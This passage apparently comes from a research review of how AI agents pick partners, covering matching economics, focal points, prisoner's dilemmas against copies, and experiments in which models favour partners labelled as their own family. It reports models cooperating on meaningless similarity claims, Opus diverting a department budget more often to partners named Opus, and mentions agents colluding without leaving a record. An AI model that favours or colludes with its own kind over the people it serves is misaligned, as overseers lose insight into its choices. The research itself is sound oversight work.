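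When a pair's output depends only on the higher skill, a weak worker can bargain for a strong partner. Two strong workers together earn 1 each. A mixed pair produces 2, so the weak worker can offer the strong one more than 1 and still keep more than the 0.5 it would earn with another weak worker.

AI agents do some jobs that need both partners to succeed and others that need only one. Suppose two agents do their part of a job correctly 90 per cent of the time, two others do so 60 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Moving a database might fail unless both partners do their halves correctly. Pairs of equals would then complete 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.17 moves on average, and mixed pairs 0.54 + 0.54 = 1.08. If the partners are looking for a fault and only one of them needs to find it, pairs of equals would find 0.99 + 0.84 = 1.83 faults on average, and mixed pairs 0.96 + 0.96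 = 1.92. The agents should therefore pair with equals for the move and with unequals for the search, whatever their final goals, as long as those goals require the work to be done. If models from one family also have similar skills, sorting by skill could easily look like loyalty to the family.

Partners can also be alike in some traits and different in others. *Gary Becker's Contribution to the Economics of Matching and Marriage* makes this point about couples, whose similarity in a given trait can depend on what that trait does for the household. The database agent might likewise do best with a partner that is as reliable as itself but has different access rights. An observer could call such a partner similar or different, depending on which trait they record.

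### Likeness from the available pool

Becker's workers have reasons for their choices, but similar partners can also come together when nobody has any preference about partners. Xie, Cheng and Zhou (2015), in *Assortative mating without assortative preference*, showed how this could happen in marriage. People who marry late differ systematically from those who married early, so people who marry at around the same time tend to resemble one another. This explanation requires neither a preference for similarity nor complementary attributes.

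The same could happen on a job board where agents pair at random with whoever is looking in the same hour. If 100 agents from family A and 100 from family B all looked at once, about half of the pairs would be same-family. But if A's agents tended to finish their earlier work sooner, 80 of them and 20 of B's might look in the first hour, and the rest in the second. The share of same-family pairs would then rise to about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent, although no agent had read a model name.

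To establish a preference, the observer therefore needs to know which pairs formed, which candidates were available each time, and how often a random choice among them would have produced a similar pair. In Anthropic's swarms, all of the agents were copies, so a random choice would always have produced a similar pair.

*Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* describes a third way for similar partners to meet. In its simulations, individuals inherit both a trait and a preference for some level of that trait. The two become correlated over generations, so individuals who have the trait also tend to look for it and end up with each other. This pairing did not emerge when preferences were random rather than inherited. Something similar is conceivable for language models, since the same training process shapes both how a model writes and what it judges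 to be good writing. A terse model that prefers terse partners would often choose related models without looking for relatedness. This is only an analogy, since the simulations concern animals and people.

### Six candidates with different personalities

An experiment that fixes the job and the pool of candidates leaves fewer explanations for an agent's choice of partner. Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Not Birds of a Feather* to test whether language-model agents prefer partners with a personality like their own. One agent, called the host, received a task and had to choose one of six candidates to work with.

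The candidates differed only in a short description based on the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits. Five candidates were each high on one trait: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. Each of their descriptions named a strength and a drawback. The neurotic candidate, for instance, was quick to notice risks but could become anxious under pressure. The sixth candidate was moderate on all five traits. Hosts also read a statement that all the candidates ran on the same model and had identical capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. Wang and colleagues shuffled the candidates' names and order on every trial.

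In the first study, the host had no assigned personality. Wang and colleagues ran 15 tasks from five categories ten times each, for a total of 150 trials. If personality made no difference, the host should have chosen each of the six candidates about 25 times. It chose the conscientious candidate 103 times, the open one 33 times and the neurotic one 14 times, and never chose the other three.

The choice depended heavily on the task:

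- For creative work, such as inventing a theme and exhibits for a museum hall about the deep ocean, every host chose the open candidate.
- For strategic planning and for problem solving, 96.7 per cent chose the conscientious candidate.
- For combining information from several sources, 90 per cent chose the conscientious candidate.
- For analytical reasoning, such as checking a city's claim that a bus lane had shortened commutes, 60 per cent chose the conscientious candidate and 36.7 per cent the neurotic one, nearly always because it would be vigilant about flaws.

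The hosts evidently treated personality as a sign of ability, even though they had read that the candidates were equally capable. They had some reason to do this, because one candidate's description included the phrase "reliably finishes what it starts", which seems to describe ability as well as personality.

In the second study, the host itself had one of the five marked personalities. There were 45 trials for each personality, 225 in total, and the six candidates always included one with the same personality as the host. Hosts chose that candidate in 25 trials, or 11.1 per cent, compared with the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice.

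Wang and colleagues compared each host with the neutral hosts of the first study, which is a better baseline than random choice. A conscientious host that chooses the conscientious candidate may prefer similar partners, or it may just be making the choice that most hosts make for that task. If hosts prefer similar partners, they should choose the candidate who resembles them more often than the neutral hosts chose that candidate. If they look for traits they lack, they should choose it less often, and if only the task matters, the rates should be the same.

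| Host's personality | Chose its own type | Neutral hosts that chose this type |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 28.9% (13 of 45) | 68.7% |
| Open | 24.4% (11 of 45) | 22.0% |
| Neurotic | 2.2% (1 of 45) | 9.3% |
| Extraverted | 0% (0 of 45) | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% (0 of 45) | 0% |
| All hosts | 11.1% (25 of 225) | 20.0% (average) |

The table shows no sign of a preference for similar partners, or of a general aversion to them. If hosts had followed the task alone, about 45 of the 225 would have picked their own type, but only about 25 did. Conscientious hosts account for about 18 of that difference of 20. Open hosts chose as neutral hosts did, and extraverted and agreeable hosts couldn't fall below their baseline of zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the task alone might explain why hosts chose their own type less often than chance, but their own baseline counts against this, because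 following the task would have put the rate at 20 per cent, which is above chance.

The evidence for complementarity comes mostly from conscientious hosts. They chose the neurotic candidate in 35.6 per cent of trials and the open one in 33.3 per cent, typically explaining that they could already carry out a plan and needed someone to find errors or supply ideas. This fits Becker's second case, in which more of the same skill adds little.

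However, a conscientious host that recruited the neurotic candidate may have found a partner with working habits much like its own. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate texts that agents wrote in character, without telling it which personality had produced which text. It gave the neurotic agents 6.67 out of 7 for conscientiousness and the conscientious agents 6.50. The hosts saw only descriptions of the candidates, not these texts, but the neurotic candidate's description mentioned frequent double-checking. On this reading, only the hosts that chose the open candidate clearly chose a different kind of worker.

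Wang and colleagues also measured how far apart hosts and partners were on the five traits. The average distance was 2.51, compared with 2.22 for random choice. Any two different high-trait candidates are 2.83 apart, so the average adds little beyond how often hosts chose their own type. Following the task alone would also have raised the average from 2.22 to about 2.26.

Every host and candidate ran on a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and other models might choose differently. The hosts read profiles and never saw the candidates work. The wording of a drawback may have mattered as much as the trait. No host in either study chose the agreeable candidate, whose listed drawback was a reluctance to disagree. Wang and colleagues note that one review of research on human teams found agreeableness among the traits most closely related to performance, though a later review found a weaker relation.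 They suggest that hosts may think about the task and overlook the working relationship.

The experiment can't show whether agents look for partners that share their goals, mainly because it varied the candidates' personalities rather than their goals. No description mentioned what a candidate wanted, and all of the hosts had simply been asked to get a task done. Partners also had no way to betray the host, so the loss L in the value model was close to zero and a host had little reason to ask about a candidate's goals. The results do show that agents can have strong and consistent preferences about partners that don't depend on the partners' goals.

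### When language models choose friends

Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, found the preference for similar partners that Wang and colleagues were looking for. They gave each of 50 simulated people a random hobby, favourite colour and location in the United States, then had a language model choose up to five others for each person "to be friends with". They measured the result with an assortativity coefficient, which is 1 if every tie joins people with the same attribute, about 0 if ties are unrelated to the attribute, and negative if ties mostly join people who differ. The coefficient was positive for every attribute with all four models they tested. Lucky number mattered less, but favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby, although a common hobby seems a much better basis for a friendship.

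*Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found the same tendency, known as homophily, in more than a million decisions by four models. A model played a new member of a social network and was given one attribute, such as an age group or political orientation. It saw the same type of attribute and the number of connections for a random sample of 50 existing members, then chose three of them. The models chose the most popular members when they saw only the number of connections, but often chose similar members over more popular ones when they also saw an attribute. The mix of available members can't explain this, because the network started out balanced, each sample was random, and the coefficient corrects for that mix.

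Political orientation sorted the networks most strongly, but this is weak evidence that models look for partners with the same aims. The other belief-related attribute, whether someone practised a religion, had no more influence than age or ethnicity. The members also had nothing to do together, so there was no outcome for them to rank. *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (2026) found that political sorting hardly changed with the language of the prompt, while religious sorting changed a great deal, especially in Hindi. The political result therefore looks robust, but it still concerns labels that the researchers assigned.

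Several differences could explain why these models chose similar partners and those of Wang and colleagues did not:

- **The relationship.** Friends are often alike, and the text that models learn from presumably reflects this. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used familiar social terms on purpose, so that the models would draw on what they knew about people. A host that needs a bus-lane claim checked has a different question to answer.
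- **The visible attributes.** The friend-seekers saw colours, ages or political labels, which say little about ability. Hosts saw descriptions that they could read as lists of strengths.
- **The price of likeness.** With two categories and 50 candidates, a newcomer would usually find around 25 members of its own kind, and could often pick a popular one. A host had only one candidate like itself and, for most tasks, had to pass over an apparent specialist to choose it.

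The best evidence for the first of these comes from Papachristou and Yuan's work, because they tested the same models on different kinds of real networks. They removed one tie from each of many people and asked a model to choose each person's new contact from a short list that included the lost one. They then estimated how much the choice depended on a candidate's popularity, similarity and number of mutual contacts. In their equation, the odds of choosing a candidate are proportional to its similarity score raised to the power θ, so the model is more likely to choose similar candidates if θ is positive and dissimilar ones if it is negative.

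For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, θ was 0.55 in a network of Facebook friends at a university and −2.44 in a company's network of calls and messages. Doubling a candidate's similarity score would multiply the odds of choosing that candidate by about 1.5 in the Facebook network and by about 0.2 in the company network. The sign of θ also changed for the other models, including GPT-4, which went from 1.95 to −1.84.

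Papachristou and Yuan attribute the reversal to career prospects. The company's employees were either managers or subordinates, and a connection to a manager is useful to a subordinate. If so, the negative number isn't evidence that people prefer those who differ from them, and the positive number isn't evidence that friends share goals. If everyone in the company wants to know managers, subordinates will seem to prefer people unlike themselves, while managers will seem to prefer people like themselves. The average will be negative if there are more subordinates than managers. Similarly, in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks, members without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them.

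The gap between the two lines of research is still partly unexplained. The network studies mostly used older models, and neither they nor Wang and colleagues had one model choose both a friend and a task partner from the same list. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier work usually treated gender as a fixed label that researchers assigned in advance, and the same is true of most attributes in these experiments. When a model plays a 25-year-old conservative and befriends other conservatives, its choice may show much more about how it thinks such a person behaves than about whom it would recruit for its own work.

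### Groups that form around skills

The experiments so far concern one chooser at a time. When many agents choose at once, each choice affects who is left for the others. Game theorists model this as a hedonic game, in which players divide themselves into groups and each player cares only about who is in its own group.

Guo and colleagues turn their skill-based measure of a coalition's value into a hedonic game. They average the group's best scores in mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, then subtract 0.15 × k^1.3 for coordination among its k agents. Each agent prefers the group where an equal split of the remainder gives it the most. This extends Becker's higher-skill case to several skills.

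A group arrangement is stable if no agent would rather join another group or work alone. Some sets of agents have no stable arrangement. In one example, agent H has a skill of 1 and agent L a skill of 0.4. Alone, H gets 0.85 and L gets 0.25, while together they get about 0.32 each. L therefore wants to join H, and H wants to leave as soon as L arrives. An observer who saw them together might take them for allies, although H would do better alone.

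In tests with GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 agents, mixed-model groups answered 81 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 68 to 76 per cent for groups that used a single model, so different strengths evidently helped. But these tests provide little evidence of what agents prefer without guidance, because the most successful prompt included instructions to look for complementary strengths and estimate their own share of the value. The theory also fits the tests poorly. With the costs that Guo and colleagues chose, the agents in their worked example would get only 0.10 each as a pair, compared with about 0.3 each alone, so they shouldn't form a group.

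Under the model's way of valuing partners, no partner is worth less than an exact copy. Suppose the database agent scores 0.9 on queries and 0.3 on accounting. A copy has the same scores, so the pair's best scores are still 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60. Pairing with the outside developer's model, which scores 0.4 and 0.8, would raise the average to 0.85, and even a weak model with scores of 0.1 and 0.4 would raise it to 0.65. The coordination penalty is the same for any pair, so it doesn't change this ranking.

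The copy in finance has the same weights as the agent, but if its post gives it access to the accounts, it has a complementary capability and the agent has an ordinary reason to write to it. This model also leaves out some jobs, such as those in which both partners must succeed or two identical workers finish twice as much. But if a copy has no extra access and the job rewards only the best skill in each area, an agent that keeps choosing it must have some other reason, such as being able to predict what the copy will do, favouring its own model name or expecting the copy to share its goals.

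## Copies as partners: focal points and correlated decisions

A copy may add no skill that the database agent lacks, but it tends to do what the agent would do in its place. This likeness can help the two agents settle on the same option without talking, and it can make cooperation worthwhile for an agent that cares only about its own score. Either advantage could lead an agent to choose its copy even if the two want different things.

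### Agreeing without talking

Suppose the database agent and a partner each hold half of a customer list and have to save the halves in the same folder. They can't exchange messages, and there are ten equally suitable folders. If both pick at random, they match 10 per cent of the time. If each picks the folder called "main" 80 per cent of the time, they meet there 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time. If they spread their other picks evenly over the remaining nine folders, they sometimes match there too, which raises the total to 64.4 per cent.

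The economist Thomas Schelling called an option like "main" a focal point, meaning one that parties who cannot communicate expect each other to pick. In one of his games, two people win a prize if they both call heads or both call tails. People often win by calling heads, although the rules treat heads and tails alike.

A strong preference for one option helps only if the partner prefers the same option. An outside model that picked the folder "archive" 80 per cent of the time would match the database agent in about 4 per cent of cases, which is worse than picking at random.

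Copies tend to make the same choice because they compute the same probabilities when they read the same text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, including any odd preferences left over from training, and the program that runs it then draws one. If a model picks option k with probability p_k, the probability that two copies match is the sum of p_k² over all the options. The probability that the model matches a different one, with probabilities q_k, is the sum of p_k × q_k. Since (p_k − q_k)² is never negative, the probability that the two models match can't exceed the average of their matching rates with their own copies. So if everyone reads the same prompt, copies will on average match at least as often as different models do, and the only open question is the size of the gap.

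Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured that gap. They asked 16 models to name a city, a colour, a letter and items from nine other categories, 50 times each under three sets of instructions. One set asked for any valid answer, one promised a reward for matching another player's answer, and one promised a reward for giving a different answer. They also gave the task to 301 people. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

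| Instruction | Two copies | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Give the same answer as the other player | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Give a different answer from the other player | 27% | 9% | 4% |

The models changed their usual answers when they had an incentive to match. Asked for any positive number, they chose the number 1 in 5.8 per cent of cases without the incentive and in 78.8 per cent with it. The incentive did not help every model, though. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its copies less often with it (79 per cent of the time) than without it (89 per cent).

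Copies are better partners than different models for jobs that require matching, with a success rate of 72 per cent compared with 53. Their likeness makes them worse partners for jobs that require spreading out, such as searching different servers for a fault. Copies managed to differ 73 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for different models. An agent that picks partners for ease of coordination should therefore want a copy for the first kind of job and a different model for the second, and an agent that wants a copy for both has some other reason.

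It isn't clear that the models take any of this into account. When Ballestero and colleagues told them that the other player was an identical copy, the matching rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The copies matched because they were alike, and being told so made little difference. Similarity can therefore explain why a team of copies coordinates well, but it explains an agent's choice of a copy only if the agent expects the similarity to help.

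Models may find it harder to coordinate with people than with other models. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the task was to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. More reasoning didn't improve coordination and could worsen it. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate rationale and then picked the first option from a list the researchers had shuffled.

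A simple instruction closed much of the gap between different models. When Aharon and colleagues asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, a mixed group of models coordinated as well as people or better. An operator could presumably use the same instruction to make an outside model easier to coordinate with, which would weaken this reason for choosing a copy.

Two other things weaken it further in the company's database. First, the copy in finance reads a different system prompt, so its probabilities differ from the agent's. In a further test, Ballestero and colleagues gave each instance of a model a different human character to act for, and the results moved closer to those for people. Second, agents that can send messages can agree on a folder. Focal points matter most where contact is slow, impossible or risky, as it might be for agents that want to collude without leaving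 a record.

None of these results shows that copies share a goal. The games reward both players for a match, so their interests coincide by design. Two agents that each care only about their own rewards would have the same reason to look for "main" as two agents that want the customer list to be complete.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Choosing the same folder suits both partners, but in a prisoner's dilemma each partner would gain by taking advantage of the other. Suppose the database agent and the copy in finance share a server overnight. Each can hold back (cooperate) or take all the processing time it can get (defect), and neither knows what the other is doing. Each has a self-regarding goal, so it counts only the points for its own tasks. The database agent's points are listed first.

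| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about. The agent can't influence the copy's choice, so it should treat that choice as fixed, even if unknown. If the copy cooperates with probability x, the agent can expect 2x points from cooperating and 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x from defecting, which is one point more whatever x is.

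In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act by what it should expect given that it has chosen that act. An agent that cooperates has reason to think that its copy, which reasons in the same way, is cooperating too. If the copy is certain to make the same choice, the agent should expect 2 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it should cooperate. This is a correlated decision, meaning that the agent's choice tends to match its partner's although neither causes the other.

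In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) described trying to get people to reason this way. In 1983 he asked twenty friends to each choose one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), as their move against every other player. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them to get as much money as they could for themselves and to ignore how much the others got. Of the first seven replies he describes, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had tossed a coin. One defector had lost sleep over the problem but couldn't see how his choice would affect anyone else's.

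Hofstadter thought they had missed the point. Two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the country who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact. If reasoning also settles the dilemma, all rational players must reach the same answer, so the only possible outcomes are that everyone cooperates or that everyone defects. Since mutual cooperation pays more, each should cooperate. He called players who reason this way "superrational".

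The argument was weak for twenty friends, because people disagree about which arguments are good. It suits copies much better, since they run on the same weights. The copies don't even need to be rational, since Lewis (1979) pointed out in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality.

Lewis nevertheless held that a prisoner should defect. He compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take or leave a thousand dollars, and also receives a million if and only if someone has predicted that the player will leave the thousand. One way to predict a person's choice is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch what it does. A fellow prisoner is a rough replica, so each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem with the other as the predictor. Lewis thought the player should take the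 thousand, because doing so has no effect on whether the million arrives and leaves the player a thousand dollars richer either way. He thought a prisoner should defect for the same reason, however alike the partners were, and even if they were certain to decide alike.

Leslie (1991) drew the opposite lesson from the case of an exact double. If the double is bound to throw a stone whenever Leslie does, then Leslie's throw "quasi-causes" the double's. He granted that this is not true causation, but thought it just as good for ensuring that something happens.

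Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but an observer only needs to know which way an AI agent reasons and how closely it expects its choice to match its partner's.

### How much correlation is enough

Let d be the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent does, minus the probability that the copy cooperates if the agent defects. It is 0 if the two choices are independent and 1 if they always match. In the game above, cooperating costs the agent one point, and the copy's cooperation is worth two points to it. An evidential reasoner should therefore cooperate if

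2 × d > 1, or d > 0.5

Suppose the copy matches the agent with the same probability whichever way the agent chooses. At a match rate of 80 per cent, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and cooperating is better. At 75 per cent, d is 0.5, and the two acts are equally good. At 60 per cent, d is 0.2, and even an evidential reasoner should defect.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Let r be what an agent gives up by cooperating divided by what it gains from its partner's cooperation. Here r is 1/2. Lewis showed that the two theories disagree whenever the average match rate exceeds (1 + r)/2. If cooperating means giving up a thousand dollars and the partner's cooperation is worth a million, r is 0.001 and the threshold is 50.05 per cent, so the theories disagree even when a replica matches the agent's choice only slightly more often than chance. When partners can help each other a lot while giving up little,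 a very loose similarity could be enough to make evidential reasoners cooperate.

The calculation holds even if the agent doesn't care about its copy's points. An agent that wanted to maximize the total would cooperate even at d = 0, because it loses one point by cooperating and its partner gains two. Cooperation with a close copy is therefore consistent with both a shared goal and a selfish one. Selfishness is a weaker explanation when the partner's choices are unrelated to the agent's, at least if the two will never meet again.

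### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to such similarity. They used the payoffs in the table above and told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They also instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other agent was doing the same. They collected ten answers from each model at each percentage.

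Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, the models split into several groups:

- Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100. Each reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent.
- GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100 per cent.
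- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of cases, and not at all above that.
- GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, mixed the two acts at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The first group's switching points are about what evidential reasoning would predict. An "80 per cent similar" partner might match the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise do the opposite. On that reading, cooperation has the higher expected payoff at scores above 75 per cent. Or the partner might copy the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise defect, as a selfish player would. Then d equals the score, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff above 50 per cent. Kundu and colleagues found both readings in the models' written reasoning, the second more often. When they raised the value of a partner's cooperation without raising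 what an agent gave up by cooperating, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at scores of only 10 to 30 per cent, as expected with a lower r. GPT 5.4 mini still defected. In its reasoning, it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control, as causal decision theory recommends.

Another model sorted the written reasoning by the justifications it contained. The pursuit of the agent's own points was important throughout. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, up to 96 per cent of cases, while arguments from the good of both players were mostly absent. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a choice, but here it agrees with the behaviour. Models that wanted a high total for both players would have cooperated at a score of 0 per cent, and these didn't. (The prompt had told them to count only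 their own points, so this shows how they pursued an assigned goal, not what they would want without one.)

The weak part of the models' reasoning was their trust in the score. Kundu and colleagues repeated the test and told the models what data the score supposedly came from, such as expert exam questions, moral dilemmas, a personality test, or the models' choices in this same kind of game. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the score measured agreement between random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how another agent will choose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that these scores were noise, but when the meaningless score reached 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told that a score existed but was unavailable.

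Scores based on the models' actual agreement had a similar problem. The models' answers to a difficult exam differed so much that, when given these scores, the models averaged 1.02 points in the dilemma, barely more than the 1 point from constant defection. Kundu and colleagues then let the models read each other's answers and explanations from the same exam and judge the similarity themselves. Although the models were no more alike than before, they judged their similarity to be much higher, and their average rose to 1.62 points.

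A model's cooperation with a supposed lookalike is therefore poor evidence that the two are alike, let alone that they share goals. It may show only that someone told the model they were alike. Defection is also poor evidence that two models differ, since GPT 5.4 mini would defect against a perfect copy with exactly the same instructions.

Kundu and colleagues cite work by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which agents learned whether their partner would reach the same conclusion as they did. The agents cooperated based on this expected agreement, not on whether the partner was the same model. Such an agent would have no reason to prefer a copy of itself over a different model that reasons the same way.

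### Models told that they face themselves

If a number can change how a model treats its partner, a name might too. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) tested this with a public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to many levels of cooperation. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and could put any number into a common pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. With two players, each point contributed lowered the contributor's total by 0.2 points and raised the other player's by 0.8. If both contributed everything, each earned 16 points a round, compared with 10 if neither contributed.

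The players were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Some had instructions to put collective welfare first, some to maximise their own payoff, and some received only the rules. In one condition the prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent", and in the other it gave the player's own model name. In the first two studies this name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. So any effect had to come from the prompt's description of the opponent.

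The table shows how many more points per round the models contributed, on average, when told they faced themselves. In each case, both players had the same type of prompt.

| Model | Study 1, collective | Study 1, selfish | Study 2, collective | Study 2, selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
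| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, selfish models gave two to three points more to a supposed copy, as the correlated-decisions explanation would predict. An agent loses only 0.2 points for each point it gives and gains 0.8 for each point its partner gives, so even a modest correlation would make giving worthwhile. But an agent might also give early in a long game to keep the other player giving, and it may think a copy is more likely to give in return.

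Collective models, on the other hand, gave less to a supposed copy. Neither a shared goal nor a correlated decision explains this well, since both are reasons to give at least as much. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary of being exploited. When both players were neutral in this study, the amount they gave changed by at most about half a point.

The wording of the first study's prompts may have caused part of the effect. The prompts repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round, and Sonnet 4 sometimes took this as a hint. In one game, it noted that it had received its seventh reminder and remarked on the growing emphasis on competition. The second study used reworded prompts without the reminders or the request for reasons. The effects were much smaller, and the selfish models no longer moved in a common direction.

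In the third study, four real copies of one model played together with the same type of prompt. This time, with collective prompts, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing itself. With selfish prompts, Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more, and Llama 4 gave less. Five of the twelve comparisons were not statistically significant.

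A model's own name can evidently change how it plays, but not always in the same direction. If the name had led the models to assume a shared goal, they should have given more in every study, whatever their prompt. The results fit better with the idea that the name changes what a model expects the other player to do, and that the effect of this expectation depends on the model's instructions and small details of wording. Experiments that swap the labels can test more directly the separate question of whether models favour a partner for carrying their own name.

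Instructions can also make copies less alike. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each of three models write 512 strategies with a collective attitude and 512 with a selfish one for each of three games similar to the public goods game. They compared how the strategies responded to every possible history of a short game. In all three games, the collective and selfish strategies differed less for Gemini than for Claude or GPT. A copy of the database agent with a different attitude in its system prompt may therefore be a poor guide to what the agent itself will do. An agent that relied on correlated decisions should look at its copy's instructions as well as its weights.

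### When the agent can choose its partner

All of these experiments assigned the partners, so they show how models behave towards a copy but not whether they would choose one. An agent that would cooperate with its copy might still choose a different partner if it could do better by exploiting that partner.

Suppose the database agent can play the server game with either an exact copy of itself or a stranger whose choice is independent of its own. The table gives the value of each partner to three kinds of agent. Two care only about their own points, but one reasons evidentially and the other causally. The third wants as many points as possible, no matter who gets them, so it shares a goal with its copy.

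| Agent | Exact copy | Stranger that cooperates 20% of the time | Stranger that cooperates 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, evidential | 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Own points, causal | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Total points | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

The causal reasoner should avoid its copy, which will defect just as it does, because it does better with anyone who might cooperate. The evidential reasoner should choose its copy over the uncooperative stranger, but should choose the cooperative stranger over its copy and then defect. Only the agent that wants a high total payoff should stay with its copy in both cases.

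Researchers can therefore distinguish correlated decisions from a shared goal by having the agent choose between a copy and a cooperative stranger, but not if the stranger is uncooperative. The test works only if the agent believes what it is told about the candidates, and the responses to random similarity scores suggest it might believe this too easily. An agent that accepted 2 points instead of 2.6 to stay with its copy might still have a reason other than a shared goal, such as a preference for its own model's name.

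## Favouritism towards one's own model family

An agent that favours its own model family chooses partners by model name, whatever their goals. This is hard for an observer to identify because models with the same name are usually alike in other ways. The copy in finance has the database agent's name, but it also writes and reasons like the agent and may have picked up the same goals in training. To find out which of these matters, someone could tell the database agent that its copy is the outside developer's model and that the outside model is its copy. An agent that looks for a shared goal should stay with the real copy if it can recognise it, while one that favours its family will choose the model it was told is its copy.

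### Swapping names in a purchasing department

Cassel and colleagues made this swap in a test where two agents ran the purchasing desks of one department. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the Cedar desk, which held the whole budget of $12,382 and had a list of six items costing $12,245 in total. The Spruce desk had no money, and its list of cheaper items came to $1,987. Opus could pay for Spruce's list only by giving up at least one of its own items, and Spruce had nothing to offer in return. The instructions didn't tell the desks to share or to compete.

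In the main version of the test, every agent appeared under its true name. Opus paid for another Opus in 45 per cent of sessions and for the four other models in 21 per cent on average. This could be because of the name, or because Opus is better at asking for money, since the models' requests ranged from ones with calculations to one-line demands. Cassel and colleagues therefore ran another 320 sessions in which they independently varied Spruce's real model and the model name that Cedar saw for it. The agent at Spruce always saw its own true name, so the false label couldn't change how it asked.

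| Real model at Spruce | Name shown to Cedar | Sessions in which Cedar paid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 58.8% (47 of 80) |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | 51.3% (41 of 80) |
| Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | 15.0% (12 of 80) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 26.3% (21 of 80) |

Each name appears equally often with each model, so any difference in how Opus and GPT-5.5 behave affects both names equally. Averaged over the two models, Spruce got the money in 55.0 per cent of sessions when it was named Opus and in 20.6 per cent when it was named GPT-5.5. Averaged over the two names, it got the money in 36.9 per cent of sessions when it was actually Opus and in 38.8 per cent when it was actually GPT-5.5, which is no more than a chance difference. GPT-5.5 under the name Opus got the money more than three times as often as Opus under the name GPT-5.5.

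Whichever model name was shown, the correctly labelled agent did somewhat better than the mislabelled one. This may also be chance. But a real Opus at Spruce could see that Cedar was another Opus, and if it was labelled "GPT-5.5", any appeal to what they had in common would have looked strange.

Changing the partner's name didn't change its goals. Spruce had the same job in all four rows, and any goals a model brought from training stayed with that model. An actual shared goal therefore can't explain the gap between 55 and 21 per cent. Expected skill doesn't seem to explain it either, because Opus rated both models at about 75 out of 100 for capability.

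### What the name may have meant to Opus

It is still possible that Opus believed a partner called Opus wanted the same thing. In the version where Spruce's list had eight items, buying only Cedar's list would get the department 6 of its 14 items, and paying for Spruce's would get it 13. Whatever the partner's name, an agent that wanted the department to have as much as possible should pay, and one that cared only about its own list should refuse. Opus seems to have switched between these attitudes depending on the name. It justified paying as efficient in 76 per cent of sessions with partners labelled as Claude, and justified keeping the money as focusing on its own task in 87 per cent of sessions with partners labelled as other models.

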